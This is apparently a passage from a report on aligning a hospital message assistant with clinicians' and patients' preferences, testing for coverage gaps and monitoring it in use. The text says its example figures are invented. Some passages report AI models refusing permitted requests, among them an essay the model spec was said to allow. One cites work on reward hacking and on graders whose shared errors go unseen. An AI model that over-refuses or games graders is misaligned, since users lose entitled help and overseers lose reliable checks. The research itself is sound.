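*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* also found that patients preferred AI drafts, by 0.30 points out of five for satisfaction and 0.43 for feeling cared for. The preference held for both serious and minor topics. Bai and colleagues' result shows that a panel of clinicians can get the direction of patients' preferences wrong, but given these findings, it is not a general rule about how patients react to AI.

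Clinicians can also predict patients' choices well. *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* reports that when physicians chose between treatments as they thought patients would, their answers largely matched those patients had given to the same questions. The physicians may have done well partly because they were asked to predict patients' choices, whereas the invented hospital asked its clinicians which draft was better.

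The gap is wider in end-of-life care. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in the medical record agreed with patients' stated preferences in only 30.2% of cases. Staff and patients may have weighed the outcomes differently, but staff may also have never asked the patient or not updated the record.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

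When a patient cannot decide, a surrogate in many countries is legally expected to choose as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard, called substituted judgment, into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that this choice should determine the decision. Researchers can test the factual part by giving patients hypothetical scenarios and asking their surrogates to predict the answers.

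*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports that they did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gives a median accuracy of 71%, with individual results from 33% to 100%.

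*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates do no better than chance. An accuracy of 68% is better than chance, but it may not be better than always guessing the most common answer, as the stroke study showed. Talking may also help more than the first review suggests. In one study of 50 pairs in the dementia review, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew* concludes from other research that planning ahead does not easily make surrogates more accurate.

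Surrogates may choose wrongly for a patient even when they know what the patient wants. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some errors come from the surrogate's own attitude to risk. If people who live with the patient cannot keep their own preferences out of the decision, clinicians who have never met the patient may also struggle to do so.

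These errors led to proposals for a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their background, values and experience, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* argues that such a model might well be more accurate than most relatives, and proposes tailoring it to the individual. The claim about accuracy is extrapolated from studies of surrogates and surveys, so the model and relatives still need to be compared directly on the same patients.

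A predictor would share some of the surrogates' problems. About 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, and a model trained on earlier answers cannot anticipate that. In the German survey, physicians' most common worry, raised by 146 of them, was that the tool would dehumanise decisions. Several feared it would describe a typical patient rather than the individual.

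More accurate predictions would not settle the moral part either. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of a predictor. But a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to decide. The other five would not use a predictor because they relied on the patient's best interests. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* defines that standard as choosing whatever most promotes the patient's well-being. Most people who write to the invented hospital can speak for themselves, so the hospital can ask them instead of predicting their preferences.

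### Priorities that change with the setting

The weight patients give to accuracy or explanations in one decision may not carry over to another. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) describes a study of citizens' juries in the UK, whose members had to choose between a more accurate AI system and one that could explain its decisions. Between 86% and 92% of jurors chose accuracy for healthcare, but jurors leaned towards explanations for criminal justice. In a survey on skin conditions, however, patients gave explanations more weight (26.6%) than accuracy (20.6%). Since these results differ even within healthcare, the medical problem, the people asked or the form of the question must also matter.

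*Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts* (Holm, Ploug and colleagues, 2023) found smaller differences. The survey asked 643 Danish adults how important five safeguards were in decisions ranging from medical diagnosis to parking tickets. On a scale from 1 (completely agree that the safeguard is important) to 5 (completely disagree), the average rating for having a human responsible for the decision was 1.36 for diagnosis and 1.90 for parking tickets. Respondents considered all five safeguards important in every context, and slightly more important when the stakes were high.

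The juries had to give something up, whereas the Danish respondents could rate everything as important. Like the scenarios in which one option is better on both counts, such ratings do not show what a person would sacrifice. Holm and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure trade-offs. The invented hospital should therefore ask patients to choose between replies, separately for questions about symptoms and questions about treatment.

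### Asking both groups

The most direct way to compare experts with affected people is to put the same questions to a parallel panel of those affected. *Alignment of preferences in the treatment of multiple myeloma* (Fifer, Ho and colleagues, 2020) used choices between treatments to compare patients with this blood cancer, their carers, physicians and nurses in Australia. The invented hospital could put 60 of its scenarios, many of them involving a real trade-off, to 200 patients. It should give the patients the clinicians' estimates of the medical risks, so that any remaining difference is more likely to come from how much weight each group gives to the outcomes.

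To compare experts' preferences with those of the people affected, both panels must be asked the same questions. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), experts rated AI answers for accuracy and style while patients rated them for trust and emotional tone, so we cannot use their scores to measure how far the groups differ. The panels also have to be large enough. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, three patients and three clinicians rated the same AI doctor. The patients were somewhat more favourable about its communication, but one unusual person in either group could produce that result.

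Some answers may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that developers should check whether people have a stable preference before combining or personalising the answers. The hospital should therefore repeat a few scenarios for patients as well as clinicians.

Particular groups of patients can have different preferences from the average patient, so the hospital should also report results by subgroup. This is difficult when the groups are small, as in Vedder and colleagues' survey, where only 24 of the 189 patients were men. If the hospital divided its 200 patients into 20 groups of ten, the margin of error in each would be about 30 percentage points either way. The survey's results on education are also hard to use, because the abstract reports a stronger preference for the chatbot among less educated patients, while the detailed results show those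 patients rating the physicians higher on several qualities.

Multilevel regression with poststratification makes better use of small groups. The regression predicts people's choices from characteristics such as age and language, and lets each group depart from the general pattern in so far as it has enough data to support the difference. Poststratification then weights each group's estimate by its share of the population. It does for people what the earlier reweighting did for cases. In this invented example, patients choose between a detailed draft and a plainer one:

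| Patients | Respondents | Chose the plainer draft | Estimate from the regression | Share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, fluent in the hospital's language | 110 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 65 or over, fluent | 70 | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Under 65, not fluent | 16 | 75% | 75% | 15% |
| 65 or over, not fluent | 4 | 100% | 88% | 15% |

All four older patients who are not fluent chose the plainer draft, but four people are weak evidence that everyone like them would. In the other groups, being older adds 10 points and not being fluent adds 25, which suggests 85% for this group. If the regression gives that pattern as much weight as 16 respondents, the estimate is (4 × 100% + 16 × 85%) / 20 = 88%. Real regressions estimate this weight from the data and usually use log-odds instead of percentages.

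Among the respondents, 56.5% preferred the plainer draft. Weighting the responses to match the population raises the estimate to about 62%. Weighting assumes that people who answered resemble others in the same group, but patients who could not read the questionnaire may differ from those who could. The estimate is also an average, so the assistant still cannot tell which draft to send to a particular patient.

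### Adapting to one person

Some reward models learn from many people and then adjust to a new person after a few answers. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, the model learns a small number of typical preference patterns, called prototypes. It scores a reply for person i as

w₁ × (score under prototype 1) + … + w_K × (score under prototype K)

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Everyone shares the prototypes, so a new person's answers only have to determine the weights.

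In tests on summaries of online posts, the model used ten answers from each new person to predict that person's other choices with 91.6% accuracy. An existing personalised method scored about 91% for people in its training data but only 55% for new people. A developer who tested the existing method only on people in its training data would have missed this drop.

But the 91.6% comes from a very easy case. One group of simulated users always preferred the longer summary and the other always preferred the shorter one, so a single answer is enough to tell them apart. Patients differ in more ways than that. The model can also represent people only as mixtures of its prototypes. If the hospital learned those prototypes only from clinicians who care more about safety than convenience, the model could not represent a patient with the opposite priorities.

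In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) present a model that learns a set of features of replies and gives each person a positive or negative weight for each feature. They simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as the length of a reply or its number of adverbs. Given ten answers from each of 500 new simulated people, the model predicted their choices correctly about 70% of the time. Two general-purpose language models given the same answers did no better than chance.

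Identifying who gave each answer in the training data improved the model's accuracy. When Barreto and colleagues took the features from an ordinary reward model, which pools everyone's answers, and adapted only the weights, the result was about as accurate as with no adaptation. The hospital should therefore keep a code for each person with their answers, even if it has no immediate plans to personalise its assistant.

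Their theory also helps with recruitment. If m people each answer n questions, the main part of the bound on the error when generalising to new people is proportional to

√((variance within people / n + variance between people) / m)

Asking each person more questions reduces only the error from variance within people, while asking more people also reduces the error from variance between them. Suppose the variance is 0.2 within people and 0.02 between them (invented figures), and the hospital can collect 2,880 answers. The standard error of the group's average is 0.042 with 12 people answering 240 questions each, and 0.012 with 288 people answering ten each. Recruiting 288 clinicians would be difficult, but a hospital could find that many patients.

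In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated people with existing reward models trained on human preferences. Their method matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases. This is encouraging, but each model that stood in for a person averages many people's preferences, so the test does not show how well ten answers capture what one patient prefers.

The hospital could also let patients state their priorities in the message. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a pilot study, found that clinical language models differ in the values they apply by default and in how much they respond to what a patient says. So the hospital would have to check that its assistant gives different advice when a patient writes that avoiding another hospital visit matters most.

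Whichever method it uses, the hospital should adapt only the weights, not the medical predictions. Otherwise a parent who likes short, confident replies could teach the assistant to state a wrong dose confidently. Barreto and colleagues note that developers can add fixed features for agreed standards such as safety and factual accuracy. The hospital could let clinicians set a minimum for each of these features, then use each patient's answers to choose among the replies that meet them.

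### What an average conceals

Suppose that 51% of patients prefer one reply and 49% another. Barreto and colleagues use this split to show the limits of a single reward model. If the model always favours the majority's reply, 49% of patients get the reply they like less every time, whereas if it chooses at random in proportion to the votes, every patient gets the reply they like less about half the time. To do better, a system needs information about the individual patient.

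A single score can also hide disagreement within a group. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between reward models' scores for two answers was about as large when people disagreed about the answers as when they agreed.

Pooling clinicians and patients adds another problem, because the result can depend on the ratio between them. In the example with replies A and B, A wins if the average weight on safety is above about 0.71. The average is 0.70 with three clinicians for every patient, so B wins, but it rises to 0.72 with four, so A wins. The hospital would therefore be choosing whose priorities prevail when it decides how many of each group to recruit, perhaps without noticing.

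Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, studied a decision that affects everyone at once. Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible, and an exchange lets them swap donors. An algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. If several sets of swaps would achieve that number, it needs a way to choose between them.

In an earlier study, 289 online workers chose between fictional patients who differed in age, drinking and history of cancer. The study fitted one Bradley-Terry score to each of eight types of patient. A healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily scored 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored 0.070. In that study's form of the model, the probability that someone prefers the younger patient is 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%. But an algorithm that uses the scores to break a tie between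 these two will choose the younger patient every time, so the 40% who would prefer the older patient have no effect on the decision.

Freedman instead estimated how the weights on age, drinking and cancer vary across people. Whenever a new patient and donor join the exchange, the algorithm draws one set of weights from this distribution. It uses those weights to value the transplants the donor could provide, so it breaks some ties according to minority views.

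In five-year simulations, the chosen patients had a median rank of 3.24 out of 8 when the algorithm used sampled weights, where 1 is the most preferred type. The rank was 3.66 with a single average score and 4.06 when every patient counted equally. All three methods matched about 62% of patients, so using the full range of preferences did not reduce the number of transplants. But the ranks are based on the same sampled weights that the new algorithm uses, which gives it an advantage. A fairer test would compare the matches with the answers of people whose data Freedman had not used. The online workers were also neither transplant experts nor a representative sample of the public, and Freedman suggests that doctors, policy-makers and patients in the exchange should have more say.

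A drawback of drawing weights at random is that two patients with the same age and medical history could be treated differently because the algorithm drew different weights for their potential donors. Some people will think this is fairer than ignoring 40% of the population, others will think like cases should be treated alike, and the survey answers cannot settle the disagreement.

The invented hospital does not need a common rule for most messages, because it can send one patient a plain reply and another a detailed one. But when two patients need the same urgent appointment, it has to choose a common rule and say whose preferences it used.

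## Searching for gaps before deployment

Deciding whose preferences to use does not help with a case that nobody's preferences cover. A coverage gap is a kind of case or group of people for which the preference data give no reliable guidance. Finding the gaps often falls to a deployer that bought the system and has never seen the panel's scenarios or choices. The deployer can compare the cases it expects with what the panel judged, look for cases on which models or graders disagree, and then ask experts who did not supply the data to judge a random sample of real cases.

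### Laying expected cases over the panel's scenarios

The deployer sorts a few hundred messages from its own inbox or a pilot into the same kind of grid that helps a developer choose scenarios. It then asks the developer how many of the panel's scenarios fall into each combination of features, or cell. The developer can provide these counts without revealing the scenarios. If it refuses, the deployer should treat every cell as empty until its own tests show otherwise.

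*SIM-UT* (2026), which presents a method for testing medical triage chatbots with simulated users, contains a real table of this sort for a hearing service in South Africa. The table lists each kind of question and who asks it. One row has eight scenarios for questions from community health workers, parents and principals.

A language model can do most of the sorting. For *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, GPT-5.2 labelled most of the questions on 16 features, and two physicians who checked a sample of 80 found 97% of the labels reasonable. Back-and-forth conversations that mentioned suicidal thoughts were almost missing. Of the 73 questions that mentioned suicidal thoughts, 62 came from forum posts and only nine from the newer group of tests, which includes such conversations. Separate lists of topics and formats would hide this gap. The gap means that evidence is missing, but it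 doesn't prove that chatbots handle these conversations badly.

In the invented hospital's sample of 400 messages, 80 are from carers, 50 about an adult and 30 about a child. The expert data have no scenarios for either case and only 24 for chronic care. A missing scenario is not always a gap, because some answers, such as how to book an appointment, are the same whoever asks.

The grid cannot include everything, since ten features with four values each would give more than a million cells. The hospital should keep it to features that clinicians say would change their answer. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, faces the same growth in combinations, so it searches for failing inputs instead of filling a grid. The aim is to find failures rather than to fill cells. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, judges a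 set of tests by the failures it exposes, because research on neural networks found that greater coverage does not always catch more faults.

### Searching inside cells that look covered

Two messages can share a cell and most of their words but still need different replies. Software that searches for similar texts is poor at detecting such differences. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared three embedding models on medical phrases. "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" scored between 0.80 and 0.96 for similarity, where 1 is the maximum, while "Suspicion of tumour" and "Metastasis" scored between 0.44 and 0.67. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that researchers usually define similarity mainly by topic, which leaves out negation. Embeddings also failed to predict which HealthBench cases physicians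 would disagree about. A deployer who uses embeddings to find the nearest judged scenario may get one that calls for the opposite reply.

A better method is to change one decisive fact at a time. The hospital could take "My ankle has been swollen since Sunday" and add "I had a hip replacement two weeks ago", which makes a blood clot more likely. A clinician would confirm that the right reply changes from routine advice to urgent care, and the hospital would check whether the assistant's reply changes too.

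Researchers call such messages minimal pairs or contrast sets. The hospital should count a pair as correct only if both replies are right. An assistant that always advises urgent care would get half of the messages right but none of the pairs. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) reports that clinical language benchmarks have not adopted this kind of test, so a deployer should not assume that the developer ran one.

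A change of voice can affect a model's performance even when the facts stay the same, as paraphrase tests of reward models also suggest. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) gave 12 models the same facts in a clinician's wording and in two other voices. The average error rate rose from 36.5% to 46.2%. These models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better, although size did not predict the loss within the range tested. If a panel judged tidy scenarios, the hospital may therefore learn little from it about how a system will handle a carer's hurried account of the same illness.

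### Stress-testing a written specification

Nobody can write a contrasting version of every message, so the deployer has to decide which cases experts should read first. One method is to give the same case to several models that learned from the same guidance. If they respond differently, the guidance may not settle the case.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to model specifications, the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in conversations with Claude models. For each pair, one of three language models wrote a user question that brought the two values into conflict. In one example, the user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that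 moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Doing exactly what the user asks conflicts with what is good for the business.

Neutral questions rarely forced a hard choice, so the language models also wrote two versions of each in which the user leans strongly towards one of the values. More than 410,000 questions remained after refusals and incomplete attempts were removed. About 300,000 of them differed enough from one another to draw different responses.

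Twelve models answered the questions: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. To score their disagreement, Claude 4 Opus first described seven ways of answering each question, from 0 (extremely opposed to a value) to 6 (extremely in favour of it), and did this for both values. It then matched every response to a point on each scale. The disagreement score is

D = the larger of (standard deviation of scores on value 1, standard deviation of scores on value 2)

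The threshold for high disagreement is a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result if six models score 1 on a value and the other six score 4. At or above that threshold, at least two models are three or more points apart. More than 70,000 questions produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether disagreement indicated faults in a specification. They compared the responses of the five OpenAI models with OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification public at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged by majority vote whether each response complied. A response failed if it broke the specification or if its compliance was unclear.

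| Questions (1,000 in each sample) | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most. At least one of five different responses is likely to be bad whatever the specification says, but if all five fail, there may be no response that satisfies it. All five failed 4.6 times as often on questions where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as on random questions. When Zhang and colleagues sorted questions by level of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% at low levels to 9.7% at high ones.

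The factor of 4.6 compares about 51 questions with 11, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 2.4 to 9. Even when disagreement was high, more than 90% of questions had at least one response that passed. Using disagreement therefore makes a search for faults more efficient, but most of the flagged cases will not be contradictions in the rules.

The three judges often disagreed as well. Pairs of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 responses, and kappa for all three was 0.42. Some of their disagreements revealed unclear rules. In one case, the judges interpreted the specification's accuracy requirement in two ways. A parent had asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out well-established theories.

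A specification can also be too coarse to separate good responses from mediocre ones. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm, and all five passed, though only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

### Checking the text directly

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that disagreement between models is indirect evidence of a contradiction in a specification. Models can differ because of their training or ability, and a real contradiction stays hidden if they all resolve it the same way. Xie and colleagues instead divided OpenAI's August 2026 Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model look for conflicts in the text. To report one, the model had to describe a concrete situation in which two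 rules apply, explain why no response can satisfy both, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the problem.

The model reported 13 conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed into another program. The assistant has one rule against adding comments and another that requires it to point out false premises. When Xie and colleagues stopped requiring a concrete situation and supporting arguments, the same model reported 221 conflicts, of which reviewers confirmed only three.

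A deployer can run this check without training data if it or the developer has written down how the assistant should behave. The deployer should require a concrete case for every reported conflict, or its experts will spend most of their time on false alarms.

### From written rules to experts' choices

Preference data record only which draft was better, so they contain no written standard to check a response against. The invented hospital can still use the same method to generate cases. It lists the things its clinicians weigh, such as avoiding needless visits, catching emergencies and protecting privacy, and has a language model write messages in which two of them conflict. The figures of 4.6 and 13 do not apply to the hospital, because they describe failures to follow one written document.

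The hospital can also train two reward models on different halves of the panel, six clinicians each, and compare their choices between new drafts. Some disagreement will come from the training process itself. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports disagreement among ten reward models trained the same way on the same data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show in *Helping or Herding?* that a standard test can easily miss such gaps. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, and accuracy on data similar to the training data barely varied among them. But when two reward models built on different starting models each picked the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on two tasks.

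The hospital therefore needs a baseline, which it can get by training two reward models on the same half of the panel from different starting models. The two reward models for different halves should also have different starting models, so that only the clinicians change between the comparisons. The results could look like this (the figures are invented):

| Kind of message | Different halves of the panel: models choose different drafts | Same half: models choose different drafts |
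|---|---|---|
| Medication | 9% | 7% |
| Chronic care | 24% | 8% |
| Carers | 30% | 27% |

On carers' messages, reward models trained on choices from the same six clinicians disagree almost as much as those trained on choices from different clinicians. The data contain little information about these messages, so the hospital needs new scenarios. On chronic care, most of the disagreement appears only between models trained on different clinicians' choices. More scenarios would not remove it if the clinicians hold different views, so the hospital should first ask them why they chose differently.

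A deployer without the data can ask the developer to run this comparison. It can also give its cases to several AI systems and have several graders judge the replies. But systems from different companies learned from different guidance, so their disagreement is weaker evidence about this panel's data.

### Errors that models share

Agreement between models does not show that a case is safe. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the Model Spec, which required models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Others may dispute this, since the specification also requires factual accuracy, but a search for disagreement between models would have missed this case.

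Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A deployer who uses disagreement between models to find errors therefore cannot count on better models to make that method more reliable.

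Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes did not show which one.

Sometimes the models agree because the recorded answer is wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed. At least one refers to a figure that is not in the dataset, and in another, a typing error corrupted the answer marked as correct. No clinician has reviewed these questions. If every model contradicts one of the panel's choices, the hospital should ask clinicians to review that scenario again before deciding whether the panel or the models are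 wrong.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that graders' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the graders share. Each score is the reply's true quality plus the grader's error. For any number h,

score = (quality + h) + (error − h)

so the same scores fit a better reply with harsher graders or a worse reply with more generous ones. If three graders each give a reply 4 out of 5, they may all be right, or the reply may deserve a 1 and all three may be three points too generous. Extra graders reduce only the errors that they do not share. The earlier correction for several choices about one scenario applies here too, so ten graders whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or fewer than two, independent ones.

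Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2022 study in which choosing a reward model's training examples by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. The hospital can use disagreement to decide which cases its clinicians read first, but the clinicians also need to read cases on which the models agree. For example, if a daughter asks which tablets her father takes and every model lists them without checking whether he agreed to share this, the models' scores and replies give no sign of a problem.

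### Putting a random sample to a second panel

Evidence of a shared error has to come from outside the models. The deployer draws a new random sample of real or pilot cases and gives it to experts who did not supply the original data. The experts also receive the original guidance: the grading criteria, any written instructions and, if the developer will share them, the judged scenarios. For each case, two experts separately say whether the guidance settles what the assistant should do and, if they think it does, name the criterion or scenario that settles it. Without this last step, a clinician who knows the right reply from experience may not notice that the guidance doesn't cover the case.

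The hospital has to let clinicians answer "not settled". *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 language models which of two values they put first. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", each did so in at least 48% of the comparisons, and at least one did so in all of them. A forced choice would have recorded a preference in all of these cases. The experiment did not include people, so clinicians may choose such an answer less often, but the hospital can't find out unless it offers one.

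The experts see the assistant's reply only after they have answered, because seeing it earlier might influence how they read the guidance. They then say whether the reply is acceptable and how much harm it could do. Automated grading is not enough for these judgments. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a grading program marked 78 of 1,664 answers as wrong. An oncologist found clinically significant errors in 48 of those 78 and insignificant errors in 15, and judged the other 15 correct.

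### How many cases to sample

If a gap covers a share p of all cases, a random sample of n cases misses it completely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of cases in the gap | Chance that 100 cases miss it | Cases needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

The number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the share. The same arithmetic gave the earlier result that if 300 cases contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

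These figures assume that the experts recognise the gap whenever they see a case from it. If they notice only 80% of such cases, they have a 20% chance of missing a 2% gap when they review 100 cases, and the deployer needs 186 cases instead of 149 for a 95% chance of finding it. The experts may also dismiss a single odd case as an accident. The deployer needs 236 cases for a 95% chance that they see at least two from a 2% gap.

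A sample of 300 messages is a reasonable starting point for the invented hospital. With two experts per case, this requires 600 judgments, about a fifth of the number in the original data. The hospital should include only one message from each patient, because several messages about the same problem add little information. If the sample comes from a pilot, it provides no information about patients who did not join.

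### Looking for rare and severe cases

As with emergencies among the panel's scenarios, a random sample can easily miss a dangerous gap that affects one message in a thousand. About ten of the invented hospital's 10,000 monthly messages would be affected, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them 74% of the time. Even if the sample included one such message, the experts would have only that example to learn from.

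Experts therefore have to look for these cases deliberately. They can start from the worst outcomes, such as a death or the disclosure of a victim's address to an abusive partner, and work back to messages that could lead there. Complaints and incident reports will suggest other cases. Given a message from a carer whose father refuses his tablets, an emergency physician might ask what happens if the tablets prevent seizures, and then write that version of the message. A language model can write variations on it, which help show how far the failure extends.

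The hospital should keep these cases apart from the random sample because they were chosen for difficulty and cannot show how common a failure is.

### A gap record for carers' messages

The hospital should record each gap and what it decides to do about it. In this invented example, 60 of the 300 random messages came from carers. The second panel found that the original guidance settled 21 of them, mostly questions about appointments and opening hours. The other 39 fall into three groups.

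| What the carer asks about | Evidence | Severity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed or refused medicines | Guidance does not settle 24 messages. The panel judged no such scenarios. In the targeted search, the assistant gave the same reply about epilepsy tablets as about vitamin tablets. | High: a patient could have a seizure | Refer to a clinician and collect new judgments |
| An adult patient's records | Guidance does not settle 9 messages. All the models tested disclosed the information, so a search for disagreement found nothing. | High: nobody can undo a disclosure | Restrict: the assistant gives carers no information from the record |
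| Help with washing, meals and sleep | Guidance does not settle 6 messages. Clinicians found the assistant's replies acceptable but vague. | Low | Let the assistant answer and collect new judgments |

The hospital can restrict the assistant where patients lose little if it doesn't answer, as with records that a carer can request from the front desk. A carer whose father has missed his tablets needs an answer soon, so refusing to reply would also be dangerous. It would be better to refer such messages to clinicians, if they have time to answer. The 24 messages are 8% of the sample, which suggests about 800 a month, or 27 a day. If the clinicians could not handle that many, the hospital would have to delay the launch for carers. Collecting more data with no other precaution is acceptable only for the last group, where a poor reply does little harm while the hospital collects the data.

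The record should also name the person responsible and state what evidence would justify lifting each restriction. For missed medicines, the hospital could have its clinicians judge new scenarios, retrain the assistant and test it on new messages. If a test of 59 messages produced no dangerous replies, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%, which is too high when the tablets may prevent seizures. At 800 messages a month, the hospital could collect 300 for a larger test in under two weeks.

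## Watching for gaps in use and referring cases to people

The hospital's gap record contains only the gaps it found before launch. New gaps appear when a guideline changes, a clinic moves or a different group of patients starts sending messages. Suppose the hospital lets five other hospitals of similar size use its assistant, which now answers 2,000 messages a day. The clinicians have time to review 60 of them. The hospital, these figures and all its results below are invented.

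### Random and triggered reviews

The hospital uses 40 of its 60 daily reviews for messages flagged by a trigger, which is a rule for spotting likely trouble, such as a complaint or a patient who writes again within an hour. It picks the messages for the other 20 reviews at random from all 2,000.

Triggers find many errors per review, but only of the kinds someone thought to look for. One of the five new hospitals has no nurse on the telephone at night, yet the assistant keeps telling patients there to ring one. A patient who gets no answer will probably try somewhere else without complaining to the assistant, so nothing triggers a review. A random sample can include such a reply because it doesn't depend on the kind of error. If 1% of replies have this fault, reviewing 20 random replies a day gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one within about 15 days. The reviewer also has to know the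 hospital, because the reply looks fine to anyone who assumes a nurse will answer.

Suppose the triggers flag 200 messages a day and the clinicians choose their 40 at random from these. After 30 days, they have found serious errors in 30% of the flagged messages they read, and in 24 of the 600 messages, or 4%, in the random sample of all messages. Only the 4% estimates the overall error rate. Pooling all 1,800 reviews would give 21%, because two thirds of the reviewed messages came from the flagged group.

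The random sample can also be used to estimate how many errors the triggers miss. The triggers had not flagged 540 of its 600 messages, and six of those contained errors. That is 1.1%, or about 20 of the 1,800 unflagged messages each day. Flagged messages contain about 60 errors a day, so the triggers miss roughly a quarter of all errors. Because this estimate is based on only six messages, the true number missed could be anywhere from 7 to 44 a day, but reading those six may suggest a new trigger.

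If the hospital made all 60 daily reviews random, the margin of error on the 4% error rate would shrink from 1.6 percentage points to 0.9 after a month, but the clinicians would find only about 72 errors, compared with 384 under the mixed plan. Under the mixed plan, the hospital should not react to a single day's random sample, because 20 reviews would contain no errors on 44% of days.

### Turning experts' labels into an automated judge

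The clinicians read only 3% of the replies. A language-model judge can read all of them, but the hospital has to know how the judge's verdicts compare with the clinicians'.

Goldfarb and colleagues' white paper for Forum AI (October 2026) describes how to build an automated judge of AI responses. Senior experts look at the same AI responses in interviews and explain what they noticed and how they weighed it. A small group turns these explanations into written standards, each with a rating scale and space for reasons. Other experts then label a set of responses independently, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. If the labelers keep disagreeing about one standard, its wording or scale needs revision. Once the standards are final, developers adjust only the judge. They stop when its agreement with the labels stops improving or matches the agreement between experts.

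Goldfarb and colleagues check both the standards and the judge. Two experts have to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.67 with each other, and the judge has to score above 0.70 on F1 against the settled labels. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives that it finds, and 1 is perfect. These are the results on responses kept out of calibration:

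| What the judge decides | Alpha between two experts | F1 of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Type of news source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

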